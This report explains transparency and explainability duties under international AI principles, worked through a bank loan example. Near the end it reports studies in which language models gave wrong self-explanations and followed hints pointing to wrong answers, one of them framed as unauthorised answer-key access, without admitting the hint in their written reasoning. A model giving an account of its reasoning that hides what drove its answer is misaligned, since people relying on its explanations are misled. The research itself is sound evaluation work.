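# Transparency and responsible disclosure for AI systems under international AI principles

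## The international principles and their terms

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) states in Principle 1.3 that AI actors should "commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems". It was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is a forum in which 38 member countries, most of them wealthy, compare and coordinate their policies. "AI actors" are all those actively involved in the life of an AI system, from the people who plan it to the organisations that run it. The G20, UNESCO, the G7 and the Council of Europe have since endorsed related commitments or written their own.

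The OECD Recommendation begins by defining five terms ("AI system", "AI system lifecycle", "AI actors", "AI knowledge" and "stakeholders"), but it does not define "transparency" or "responsible disclosure". When governments revised the text in 2024, one of their stated aims was to clarify what information AI actors should provide to meet their commitment to transparency and responsible disclosure. The information should still be "meaningful" and "appropriate to the context", and in practice the organisation that holds it is the first to judge whether it is.

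The word "responsible" can be read as a reason to disclose (a responsible company tells people about its systems) or as a limit on disclosure (a responsible company thinks before it publishes). The purposes listed in Principle 1.3 favour disclosure, since they all concern people learning more, for instance what a system can do or how to challenge its output. The principle contains no instruction to withhold information. But the OECD also wants its principles "considered as a whole", and Principle 1.4 concerns security and safety. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) has a more explicit provision that transparency may need balancing against privacy, safety and security. So some restraint is probably compatible with the OECD commitment, though an organisation that withholds information ought to be able to give a reason.

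### Two meanings of "responsible disclosure"

In computer security, "responsible disclosure" has long had a different meaning. Someone who finds a flaw in a product reports it privately to whoever can fix it and publishes the details later, usually after an agreed period. The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, used the phrase in this sense in its 2023 *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under Action 2 of the code, organisations might offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders and users "to incentivize the responsible disclosure of weaknesses".

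Suppose a bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications. If the bank tells applicants that a system scores them, and explains roughly what the system can and cannot judge, that is disclosure in the OECD's sense, because an AI actor is informing people about its own system. Now suppose a researcher discovers that hiding a certain phrase in an application makes the system approve it. Posting the phrase online would invite fraud, so the researcher tells the bank and its supplier, and waits for a repair before publishing. In this case, an outsider discloses the fault, first to the few people who can fix it, and delays publication to give them time to act before attackers learn of it.

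Security specialists also call this second practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a name that avoids the clash of terms. Otherwise, a company could respond to a call for "responsible disclosure" by opening a bounty programme and believe it had met Principle 1.3, while the people whose loans it refuses had learned nothing. The two practices can also conflict. Principle 1.3 covers a system's limitations, which include unrepaired weaknesses, but a security researcher would want the details kept secret until the repair is ready. A general warning that the weakness exists may satisfy both, if it does not show an attacker where to look.

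The G7 governments treated the two practices separately in their code. They used "report" in Action 3 for what developers should tell the public about their own systems, and used "responsible disclosure" only in the passage on flaws.

### Systems, models and the people around them

The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input what to produce, such as predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. The model is the part that does the inferring. It is a mathematical function that a computer has adjusted, by training on data, until its outputs are useful. A system usually contains more than a model. A chatbot, for example, combines a language model with an interface, instructions about how to behave, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps a connection to a search engine. The same model may also be used in a tutoring app and a customer-service line.

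This matters for disclosure because different organisations hold the relevant facts. The developer, the organisation that builds or trains a model or system, knows what data went into it and how it performed in tests. The deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, knows what it is using the system for, whose data it feeds in and whether an employee checks the results. One organisation can be both, but often a hospital or an employer deploys a system built on another company's model, and can tell its patients or staff only as much about that model as the developer has told it. The OECD calls on AI actors to apply the principles "according to their respective roles", which suggests that they should divide the work but does not specify how.

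An affected person is someone about whom a system produces a prediction, recommendation or decision, whether or not that person uses the system. Examples are a loan applicant and a job candidate whose CV a system ranks before any human reads it. The OECD counts affected people as "stakeholders", which include everyone involved in or affected by AI systems, with AI actors as a subset. Someone who is affected but is not an AI actor therefore has a claim to information but no duty to provide it.

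UNESCO defines AI actors differently, as anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, and its examples include end-users. Taken literally, this would include a student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay. The definition is workable only because UNESCO ties responsibility to each actor's role, and the student's role is small. Because the definitions differ, a company that says it follows "the international principles" on AI actors has not made fully clear which group of people it means.

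Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and a large model can have billions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training away its safeguards. Under Action 6 of the Hiroshima code, developers should keep the weights of advanced systems in a secure environment with limited access. Developers can still inform the public about a model without releasing its weights.

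Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A tester might try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, or feed a screening system misleading documents. The G7 governments included red-teaming results among the things developers should report publicly. Reporting how often testers got past a safeguard helps users judge how far to trust it, but publishing the exact requests that worked could help others get past it too.

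### Five instruments and their legal force

As of late October 2026, none of the five instruments was in force as binding law. Four are voluntary by design, and the fifth, a treaty, had too few ratifications to take effect. A company that ignores Principle 1.3 therefore breaks no international rule, though governments can write the same commitments into their own laws.

The OECD text is the oldest. In May 2018 the organisation's committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group, which included more than 50 people from government, business, trade unions, universities and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD Council, meeting at ministerial level, adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019. The OECD describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that is not legally binding, but that adhering governments are expected to do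 their best to carry out. Countries outside the OECD can also adhere. Companies cannot, but the Council calls on them, as AI actors, to apply the principles.

The Council has revised the text twice. On 8 November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. A broader revision on 3 May 2024 addressed misuse, misinformation, the information that AI actors should disclose, and the ability to override or shut down a system safely. An account of Principle 1.3 written before May 2024 may therefore rest on older wording, even though the Recommendation still carries its 2019 date.

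In June 2019, a month after the OECD adopted its Recommendation, G20 leaders at the Osaka summit welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles taken from it. This created no legal obligation, but it brought the ideas to large economies outside the OECD, including China and India.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, commissioned its own Recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it on 23 November 2021. States are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", through legislation where needed. The Recommendation is mainly about ethics and human rights, and it treats transparency largely as a condition for other things. People who do not know how a decision about them was made may be unable to contest it, and may lose their right to a fair trial or an effective remedy. The Recommendation addresses states both as regulators and as AI actors, so it covers a tax office that uses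 AI to select returns for audit as well as a technology company.

The G7's code of conduct followed on 30 October 2023, after generative AI had come into wide use. Unlike the earlier texts, it was written directly for the organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The G7 governments describe it as "voluntary guidance" and as a living document that builds on the OECD principles. They ask organisations to follow it while governments work out more lasting or detailed rules. The code has no penalties. Organisations choose whether to endorse it, and the governments promised only to develop proposals for monitoring whether those that do so keep to it.

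The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, chose a treaty. Its ministers began to consider a legal framework for AI in the same month that the OECD adopted its Recommendation. A feasibility study of December 2020 set out the option of a framework convention, which lays down broad principles and leaves states considerable room in applying them. The study's three reasons were that detailed obligations might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to sign something general (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Ministers adopted the Convention on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. It takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's revision of November 2023 because of the need to harmonise terms across countries, according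 to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

A treaty binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force. The Council of Europe (2024) convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. By its second anniversary it had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Japan and Canada, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, and the Dutch government's treaty register still showed no other ratification in October. The treaty is therefore not yet in force, although the Council of Europe calls the EU its "first Party". Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from countries that are.

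Even in force, the Convention would reach most AI developers only indirectly. It would apply in full to public authorities and to private companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a state must "address" the risks their activities raise, either by applying the Convention's principles to them or by taking other appropriate measures. The Council of Europe accepts that these measures can be administrative or even voluntary. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose other measures. States need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security. The Convention also excludes national defence and, under certain conditions, research on systems not yet available for use.

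Stoyanova shows that the first drafts went further, covering private companies directly and giving individuals a right to know that they were interacting with an AI system. Neither provision survived the negotiations. The drafting sessions were confidential and governments' positions remain unpublished, so it is hard to establish who wanted the changes or what the negotiators understood by transparency. Stoyanova argues that the treaty's abstraction does not necessarily weaken its obligations, because states must read them together with human rights law. The argument is persuasive for public authorities, which human rights law already binds, but less so for private developers in a country that opts for voluntary measures, where disclosure would still depend on national law or the company's own choice.

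## What the OECD principle asks AI actors to disclose

Under Principle 1.3, AI actors should give people information for four purposes: to understand AI systems in general, to know when they are dealing with one, to understand a particular output, and to challenge an output that harms them. The OECD is fairly clear about who should receive this information, but it leaves AI actors to decide among themselves who provides it. In practice, each duty has to fall on whoever has the relevant facts and can reach the person who needs them.

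### Four purposes and their audiences

The broadest purpose of disclosure is to give people a general understanding of AI systems, "including their capabilities and limitations". The OECD doesn't name a recipient for this information, so its natural audience is the public. Developers hold most of it, but deployers hold some too. For example, if a model summarises handwritten documents badly, only the bank using it knows how many of its customers send them. Companies already have a commercial reason to publicise what their systems can do, so asking them to disclose limitations probably adds more than asking them to disclose capabilities.

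The OECD's official commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, links general understanding to public discussion of AI, which the OECD hopes will "increase acceptance and trust". An honest account of a particular system's limitations may instead lead people to accept and trust that system less, which is sometimes the right outcome.

People should also know about "their interactions with AI systems, including in the workplace". This duty falls mainly on the deployer, which runs the website, call centre or office where the interaction happens. In its commentary, the OECD says people should know when AI contributes to a prediction, recommendation or decision, as well as when they are talking to a chatbot. A narrower reading of "interactions" would cover someone chatting with a customer-service bot but leave out a loan applicant who fills in a form and later receives a letter.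 The OECD puts this disclosure ahead of any account of how the system works.

The OECD wants such notices to be proportionate to the importance of the interaction. It accepts that the spread of AI may affect whether a notice is desirable, effective or feasible. A notice is plainly warranted for a loan refusal but would not be useful beside every spelling correction. UNESCO is stricter about decisions, saying that people should be "fully informed" whenever AI makes or contributes to one. The Council of Europe would have states ensure that people are notified when they interact directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a government website. It allows exceptions where the use of AI is obvious or where a notice would defeat the purpose of using it, as it might in a police operation.

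Employers owe notice both to employees who use an AI system, such as a loan officer who works with its scores, and to employees who are subject to one, such as a warehouse worker whose speed it measures. Some governments require more than notice. In a review of how countries were applying the Recommendation, the OECD (2024) cited French, German and Italian laws that require employers to get the agreement of worker representatives before monitoring staff with digital technology, including AI.

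Under the OECD principle, AI actors should, "where feasible and useful", give people affected by a system plain information about the sources of data or input, the factors, the processes "and/or" the logic that led to its output. In a credit decision, the source might be a credit-reference file, the factor two missed payments, and the process automatic scoring followed by an employee's review. The logic would be how the missed payments lowered the score. Usually only the deployer can assemble this information for a specific person, although it may depend on the developer for part of the logic.

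The OECD leaves the form of the explanation open. It suggests that an AI actor might give the main factors in a decision, give the factors that determined it, or explain why two similar-looking cases had different outcomes. The last option could suit an applicant who was refused a loan and knows that a colleague on the same salary got one.

Since 2024 the provision has also covered the "content" that generative systems produce, so it now extends to a person about whom a chatbot writes something false. The chatbot's developer might be unable to say what led to the falsehood because, as the Council of Europe acknowledges, even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it produced an output. In such cases an organisation is likely to rely heavily on the words "where feasible".

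Finally, people harmed by an output should receive information that allows them to challenge it. The duty again falls mainly on the deployer, which is usually the organisation that acted on the output. The OECD's Principle 1.3 sets no deadline for a challenge, gives no right to a human reviewer and names no body to hear complaints. UNESCO recommends more concretely that individuals should have access to the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and freedoms, and should be able to make submissions to a designated member of staff who can review and correct the decision.

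Under the Council of Europe treaty, states would also have to give people an effective way to complain to the authorities about human rights violations. These duties apply only to systems that "significantly affect human rights", and a right to information about a particular decision arises only if the system at least "substantially informed" it. Each state decides what these phrases mean, so a bank whose staff treat an AI score as one consideration among several might owe a refused applicant this information in one country but not in another.

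### What changed between 2019 and 2024

Before the May 2024 revision, the OECD text had the same opening commitment and four purposes, but the detail was in different places.

| Subject | 2019 wording | 2024 wording |
|---|---|---|
| General understanding | Foster a general understanding of AI systems | Adds "including their capabilities and limitations" |
| Awareness | Make stakeholders aware of their interactions, including at work | Unchanged |
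| Understanding a result | Enable affected people to understand the "outcome" | "Where feasible and useful", give plain information on data sources or input, factors, processes and/or logic, so that affected people can understand the "output" |
| Challenging a result | Enable harmed people to challenge the "outcome", based on plain information on the factors and the logic | Provide information that enables harmed people to challenge the "output" |
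| Traceability | Part of Principle 1.4, on robustness, security and safety | Part of Principle 1.5, on accountability |

Shortly before the revision, the OECD reported to its Council that there was broad agreement that transparency was important, but that it was complex to put into practice. It proposed to clarify what AI actors should say about AI systems in general, what they should tell people affected by a system, and what they should tell people harmed by an output. The new wording is more specific than the old about general information and explanations, but vaguer for people who want to challenge an output.

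Under the 2019 text, a refused applicant could expect to base a challenge on "plain and easy-to-understand information on the factors, and the logic" behind the refusal. The OECD has since moved that information to the provision on understanding an output. More people benefit from it there, because the provision covers everyone affected, including those the system did not harm. For example, a patient whose scan an AI system cleared could ask what the system had looked at. But the commitment now applies only where providing the information is feasible and useful, and the words "and/or" would let an organisation name its data sources and leave out the logic. The OECD's report to the Council gives no argument for the new condition in its discussion of Principle 1.3.

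The change need not leave the refused applicant worse off. The qualifier "where feasible and useful" does not apply to the provision on challenges, which now covers whatever information a challenge requires. If an applicant cannot contest a refusal without knowing the main factors, the bank should disclose them, even if it considers a full explanation impractical. This reading is probably better, because the OECD said it aimed to clarify the commitment and nothing suggests that it wanted to narrow it. However, a company that prefers to disclose little can still point out that the text no longer explicitly links the factors and logic to challenges.

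The OECD also replaced "outcome" with "output". It does not mention this in its summary of the 2024 changes, and it still uses "outcome" in its commentary. The difference could matter where a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer refuses an application after seeing a system's score, the output is the score and the outcome is the refusal, which also depends on the officer's judgement. An applicant who learns only how the system produced the score will not know how much it affected the decision, so a bank that wants its explanation to be useful should cover both points.

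### What the qualifiers excuse, and who decides

"Meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it. A thousand pages of technical documentation would not qualify, nor would a bare statement that "decisions may involve AI". An organisation need not supply detail that the recipient could not use. In its commentary on remedies, the Council of Europe says the information must give people "an effective ability" to use it to exercise their rights. By that test, an explanation is meaningful if a refused applicant can use it to correct a mistake or to decide whether a complaint is worth making.

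"Appropriate to the context" lets the amount of disclosure vary with the stakes and the audience, so a bank should explain more about refusing credit than a music app does about its recommendations. The Council of Europe lists decisions on creditworthiness among the uses of AI whose effects states should consider, and finance among the fields where explanations are "particularly crucial". A lender can therefore hardly argue that context justifies disclosing nothing, though it could reasonably argue that publishing the exact threshold for each factor would help fraudsters.

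The phrase "consistent with the state of art" means that AI actors are not expected to provide information that nobody can yet produce. More is expected as techniques improve, so an explanation that was adequate in 2019 may not be adequate now. The phrase most naturally refers to the state of the whole field, in which case a bank cannot lower the standard by failing to learn what other banks already do. It also does not excuse an organisation from disclosing facts that require no special technique to discover, such as where the data came from or whether an employee reviewed the result.

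It is less clear whether an organisation may choose an opaque model and then use that opacity as an excuse for not explaining it. The OECD is sympathetic to such organisations in its commentary. It warns that, for some systems, requiring explainability may reduce accuracy, because developers may have to cut the number of variables until humans can follow them. The requirement may also harm privacy or security, and the extra cost may put small companies at a disadvantage.

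UNESCO wants AI actors to commit to making their algorithms explainable, and warns that a lack of transparency limits the areas in which they can legally use these systems. For UNESCO, then, opacity can be a reason not to use a system at all, while for the OECD it mainly reduces what the organisation has to explain. UNESCO's position is more convincing for loans, at least where a simpler model performs nearly as well, because a slightly more accurate score does little to help an applicant who cannot find out that the bank had the wrong data.

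The qualifier "where feasible and useful" applies only to explanations of outputs, but it probably allows organisations to withhold the most. An organisation can withhold an explanation if it is either not feasible or not useful. "Feasible" can cover cost as well as technical difficulty. The OECD does not say who should judge whether an explanation is useful. A company that has never met the applicant is badly placed to know whether an explanation would help her, and it saves money by deciding that it would not. It would be safer to offer the explanation and let the applicant decline it.

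Governments can replace an organisation's judgement on these points with rules, but they have done so in different ways. Digital Policy Alert's *Operationalising the OECD AI Principle 1.3*, which compares AI rules around the world, calls the result a "patchwork". Some rules require developers to mark AI output, others require AI actors to provide information without being asked, and others give users a right to request it. Even countries with the same kind of requirement differ in the details. The comparison covers non-binding frameworks as well as regulations, so it is better evidence of how governments interpret the principle than of what companies must do.

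The OECD's own system also offers a modest form of outside review. On 19 February 2026 the OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that it should help companies apply both the AI Principles and the OECD's older guidelines for multinational enterprises. Governments that follow those older guidelines have National Contact Points, offices that promote the guidelines and consider complaints against companies. The OECD expects that the contact points may draw on the new guidance when handling alleged violations. The guidelines are voluntary, but someone outside the company would examine whether its disclosures were good enough.

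### The dispute over source code and datasets

In its commentary, the OECD says that transparency does not normally extend to source code, other proprietary code or proprietary datasets, because they may be too technical to help anyone understand an outcome and may be subject to intellectual property rights, including trade secrets. The OECD repeats this exclusion in its 2026 guidance, with the proviso "unless required by law", but gives only the first reason.

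UNESCO makes an exception for serious threats to human rights, where transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". It allows transparency to be balanced against privacy, safety and security, but does not include trade secrets in that balance. It also calls for "enforceable transparency protocols" that would give access to information of public interest, including information that private companies hold.

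The Council of Europe takes a position between these two. Under Article 8 of its treaty, states would adopt or maintain measures for transparency and oversight throughout an AI system's life. The explanatory report describes transparency as making a system understandable, first to the appropriate AI actors and then to other stakeholders "where necessary and appropriate". This might involve telling the people concerned, or the wider public, about a system's purpose, known limitations, training methods and underlying data. In certain cases it could include information about the algorithms, subject to security, commercial and intellectual property considerations.

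States would have to strike "a proper balance" between disclosure and competing interests, which, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, include privacy, trade secrets, national security, public order and the independence of judges. They could not use this balancing to alter existing human rights law. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, so a government could strike a different balance.

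Specifying the audience resolves much of this disagreement. The OECD is right that source code would not help a refused applicant. It might not help an expert much either, because a trained model's behaviour depends largely on its weights and data. But the argument that datasets are too complex to be useful fails for an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's system refuses women more often than men with similar finances. That auditor may find the dataset more useful than anything else the bank has.

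UNESCO also uses the word "sharing", which does not have to mean publication. A regulator or a court-appointed expert could examine the material in confidence, which would answer most objections based on trade secrets. Objections based on privacy and security would remain, because a training set may contain personal records and code may help an attacker. UNESCO's balancing provision allows for both concerns.

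UNESCO's text does not specify who decides when a threat is serious enough to require sharing code or datasets. A company is unlikely to decide that its own product poses such a threat, so the exception will have little effect unless a government gives some authority the power to demand the material. The OECD's text has a proviso about legal requirements, so under either text, a dispute over code or datasets is likely to depend on national law.

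### Traceability and later inquiries

An organisation can share a dataset with an auditor only if it has kept the dataset, or at least a record of it. Under a separate duty in Principle 1.5, AI actors should ensure traceability for the datasets, processes and decisions in a system's life cycle, so that they can analyse its outputs and respond to inquiries. The OECD again qualifies this duty with the phrases "appropriate to the context" and "consistent with the state of art".

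Disclosure means telling someone something, while traceability means being able to answer when someone asks. A bank that kept perfect records but told its applicants nothing would satisfy Principle 1.5(b) and fail Principle 1.3. A bank could also send every applicant a clear explanation but have no records to show that the explanation was true.

Until 2024, traceability belonged to the principle on robustness, security and safety. The OECD moved it because the duty applies across all the principles and all phases of a system's life. Investigating a complaint about unfairness, for example, requires records just as investigating a safety failure does.

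The OECD's 2026 guidance lists what companies could document "where relevant and feasible". The list includes the sources of the data and how the company collected and processed it, the complete code with the software libraries it needs, and enough detail about parameters and computing requirements for someone to reproduce the outputs. It also covers how the company uses the outputs and monitors performance, what deficiencies and biases it knows about, and whether it has told the relevant people about them.

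The OECD includes the complete code among the records to keep, but says in the same guidance that companies need not normally disclose it. The records are for audits and inquiries, whereas the OECD wants disclosures to suit their readers, at "varying levels of detail". A consumer might get a short label, and an engineer at another company might get a technical report.

The Council of Europe treats record-keeping as part of transparency, on the grounds that records of training data, methods and decisions help people to contest a result. UNESCO places traceability under accountability, as the OECD now does, and ties it especially to conflicts with human rights. The placement makes little practical difference if an organisation keeps the records, but under the OECD's arrangement a company that reports only on "transparency" could leave out its record-keeping.

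### A loan application from three sides

Suppose a bank builds a loan screening system on another company's general-purpose language model, without having seen the model's training data. The model extracts figures such as regular income and debts from applicants' bank statements and letters. The bank's software turns these figures into a score, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The model's developer has never seen the applicants.

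The following division applies the OECD's principle and its 2026 guidance, and adds UNESCO's provision on human review. The OECD has not published a list of duties for this case.

| Party | What it should tell others | What others should tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | To the public: what the model can and cannot do. To the bank: intended uses, known errors and biases, how to interpret the outputs, and any change to the model that could affect them | From the bank: what it uses the model for and where the model fails, without identifying applicants |
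| Bank | To applicants: that AI helps to assess them and, after a refusal, the main factors, the data behind them and how to reach someone who can correct the decision. To loan officers: that the score comes from an AI system, and its weaknesses | From the developer: enough to use the model properly and explain its part in a decision. From applicants who choose to object: what the bank got wrong |
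| Applicant | Nothing under Principle 1.3, because the applicant is not an AI actor. Ordinary rules about honest applications still apply | From the bank: everything in the row above that concerns applicants |

Under the OECD guidance, the developer should disclose enough for the bank, as deployer, to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The guidance also suggests a single, regularly updated guide to a system's intended uses, its limitations and good practice in deploying it. For decisions that may significantly affect individuals, companies (in this case the bank) should explain the logic, the main parameters and the potential outcomes at a level that suits the average user.

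The bank is an AI actor under the OECD Recommendation, whichever group of companies it falls into. The OECD describes three groups: suppliers of inputs; companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and users. Financial institutions are among its examples of users, but a company that modifies an existing model and redeploys it for its own purposes can belong to the second group. The practical advice on transparency is written mainly for that group. It is still relevant to a bank that bought a finished product, because the OECD says that the groups are not rigid and that users must address the harm they cause through their own operations.

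Suppose the bank refuses an applicant because the model counted a single 600-euro hospital bill as a monthly debt. A letter saying that "an automated assessment considered a range of factors" would tell her that AI was involved, but it would not help her object. A better letter would say that the main factor was regular debt of 600 euros a month, that the figure came from her March bank statement, and that a named department can review the decision. She could then see the mistake and send the hospital's invoice as proof.

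This doesn't require anyone to explain how the language model works internally. The developer may be unable to say why the model mistook a single payment for a regular one, and the state of the art may excuse that. The bank can still report which figure the model extracted and how that figure affected the score, because its own software handled both. The qualifier therefore doesn't allow the bank to cite the model's complexity as a reason to give no explanation. How easily the bank can explain a decision depends partly on how it built the system. If it had asked the model for a simple yes or no, it would have much less to tell her.

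After the applicant's case, the bank should also warn its loan officers about one-off payments and report the error to the developer, which may have other customers with the same problem. Principle 1.5 supports this, since the OECD calls for co-operation on risks between AI actors, their suppliers and the users of their systems. The developer does not need the applicant's name or medical history.

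Disclosure is weakest between the developer and the bank. The Recommendation gives the bank no right to demand information from the developer. If the developer refuses to describe the model's known errors, the bank can negotiate for that information in its contract, test the model on past applications, or choose another supplier. It cannot offer the developer's refusal to applicants as an explanation, because it chose to use the model for lending and, under Principle 1.5, is accountable in its own role for the system's proper functioning.

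Two years later, a regulator might ask whether the same error had led the bank to refuse other people with medical bills. To answer, the bank would need to know things its letters to applicants didn't fully record, including which version of the model it was using at the time, what documents went in, what figures came out, what score followed and why the loan officer agreed with it. If the developer had since replaced the model without telling the bank, even careful records at the bank might not allow anyone to reproduce the mistake.

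## How transparency differs from explainability

Transparency concerns information about an AI system, while explainability concerns the reasons for a particular output. The OECD covers both in Principle 1.3 but describes them separately in its commentary. It says transparency "carries multiple meanings", including disclosing that AI is in use and helping people understand how organisations develop, train and operate a system. Explainability means enabling people affected by an outcome "to understand how it was arrived at".

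UNESCO defines transparency as giving "appropriate information to the respective addressees" so that they can understand a system and trust it. Its definition of explainability is broader than the OECD's because it covers both insight into the outcome and "the functioning of each algorithmic building block", including what each block contributes. If a bank can tell an applicant why it refused her but not how its language model processed her documents, it has explained the outcome but only part of the system.

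UNESCO also ties transparency and explainability together more closely than the OECD does. It says a meaningful explanation should accompany a decision "in order for the outcome to be considered transparent", unless the decision's effects are temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk. A bank that published everything about its system but gave no reasons for refusing a loan would therefore fail on transparency as well as explainability. Under the OECD text, the same bank could argue that it had fostered a general understanding of its system and that explaining the refusal was not feasible.

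### Openness without reasons, and reasons without openness

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and some developers publish more than that. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the research institute AI2 also releases the training data and code for its OLMo models. If a bank used the larger of the two models Young tested to decide on loans, anyone could inspect all 32 billion of its weights. If the model refused a loan, an expert could rerun it and get the same result, but could not find the reason by reading the weights. The openness would still be useful, because researchers could run thousands of altered applications through the model and look for unfair patterns.

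Suppose a lender keeps its scoring formula secret but tells each refused applicant, accurately, which facts lowered her score the most. She has an explanation and can use it to correct a wrong figure, but she has to trust that the reasons are true. The public knows nothing about how the lender built the system or how often it is wrong. She also cannot tell whether the formula treats people from her district worse than others, since that would show up only in a comparison of many decisions.

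### Three ways to explain a score

The most direct way to explain a decision is to make it with a model that a person can read in full, such as a short list of rules or a table of points. Two alternatives are common for more complicated models. Feature attribution divides an output among the input factors, showing how much each one raised or lowered it. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change.

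A small credit score can illustrate all three. Suppose a bank calculates:

score = 300 + 0.10 × monthly income − 0.25 × monthly debt payments − 30 × missed payments + 5 × years as a customer

An applicant earns €2,200 a month and has been a customer of the bank for four years. The bank's records show debt payments of €600 a month and one missed payment. The table compares her with a typical approved applicant. Income and debt payments are in euros, and the bank approves anyone who scores 400 or more.

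| Factor | Applicant | Her points | Typical approved applicant | Their points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting points | – | 300 | – | 300 | 0 |
| Monthly income | €2,200 | +220 | €2,500 | +250 | −30 |
| Monthly debt payments | €600 | −150 | €200 | −50 | −100 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −30 | 0 | 0 | −30 |
| Years as a customer | 4 | +20 | 6 | +30 | −10 |
| **Total** | | **360** | | **530** | **−170** |

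Because anyone can read this formula, the bank can see exactly why she fell 40 points short. Debt accounts for 100 of the 170 points between her and the typical approved applicant, so the bank can fairly call it the main factor. In a linear score, a factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the comparison value. The contributions add up to the gap between the two scores.

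They also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the average applicant, counting those the bank refused, has an income of €2,000, debt payments of €500, one missed payment and four years as a customer, which gives a score of 365. Compared with this average, the applicant's income counts 20 points in her favour, whereas in the table it counted 30 points against her. Both calculations are correct, so a bank that lists the main factors should say whom it is comparing her with.

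Attribution is harder when factors interact. Suppose another bank deducts 40 points only from applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment. Removing either problem restores all 40 points, so testing the factors one at a time would suggest that they account for 80 points together. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added, and here it would attribute 20 points of the deduction to each. This split is fair, but the applicant might prefer to know that fixing either problem would have avoided the whole deduction.

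A counterfactual explanation would tell the applicant which changes would have led the bank to approve her. She needed 40 more points on the first bank's linear score, and would have had them with €160 less in monthly debt payments, €400 more in monthly income, or eight more years as a customer. Without the missed payment she would have scored 390, and the bank would still have refused her.

Which of these changes is smallest depends on the choice of measure. In euros, the reduction in debt is the smallest. Suppose the bank instead measures each change against the range among its applicants, whose incomes span €4,000 and whose debt payments span €1,000. The change in income is then smaller, at 10% of its range compared with 16% for debt.

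The choice of counterfactual can determine whether the explanation is useful. Suppose the €600 was the hospital bill from the earlier example, misread as a monthly debt. If the bank tells the applicant that it would have approved her with debt payments of €440 or less, she can answer that she has none. Correcting the error raises her score to 510, and she gets the loan. If the bank tells her only that she needed to earn €400 more, the statement is true, but she may well give up. The bank should ideally offer several counterfactuals and the figures it used.

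### Why language models are harder to explain

In this example the language model only extracts figures, and a readable formula does the rest. If the bank instead asked the model to read the whole application and decide, there would be no fixed list of factors. The applicant's name, her spelling or the order of her sentences might affect the result. An attribution method could assign a value to each word, but if she learned that "hospital" had counted against her, she would not know whether the model had treated it as a sign of debt, of illness or of something else. Finding the smallest change that would alter the result would also be harder, because there are countless ways to rewrite a letter.

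The bank might ask the model what would have changed its decision. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works. They gave seven models simple prediction tasks about income, house prices and heart disease, with two to four facts per case. They recorded each model's prediction for every possible combination of facts, so they knew which changes would reverse it. They then asked each model to alter a case so that its prediction would flip, and checked its prediction for the altered case in a new conversation.

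With no further instruction, the models usually proposed changes that worked but were far larger than necessary. They found the smallest possible change in only 2.9% of cases. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, which doesn't show how small a change would have been enough.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models found it in 14.9% of cases, but many of their proposals no longer reversed the prediction. In the income task, the share that did fell from 97% to 36%. An applicant who relied on such an answer might pay off part of a debt, apply again and be refused again.

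Newer models may do better, but a bank doesn't have to rely on their explanations of their own decisions. Like Mayne and colleagues, it can run each proposed change through the system and report only those that reverse the decision. This doesn't require access to the model's weights, but with free text the bank can never be sure it has found the smallest change.

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

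Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. If a model wrote that an applicant's debts were too high for her income, a bank could copy that sentence into its letter refusing her credit. Researchers call such reasoning "faithful" if it includes the factors that influenced the answer. They cannot establish this just by reading the text, so they change something in the input and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

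Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question first without help and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another was that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The two OLMo models are similarly open, but their rates were 81.0% and 56.9%.

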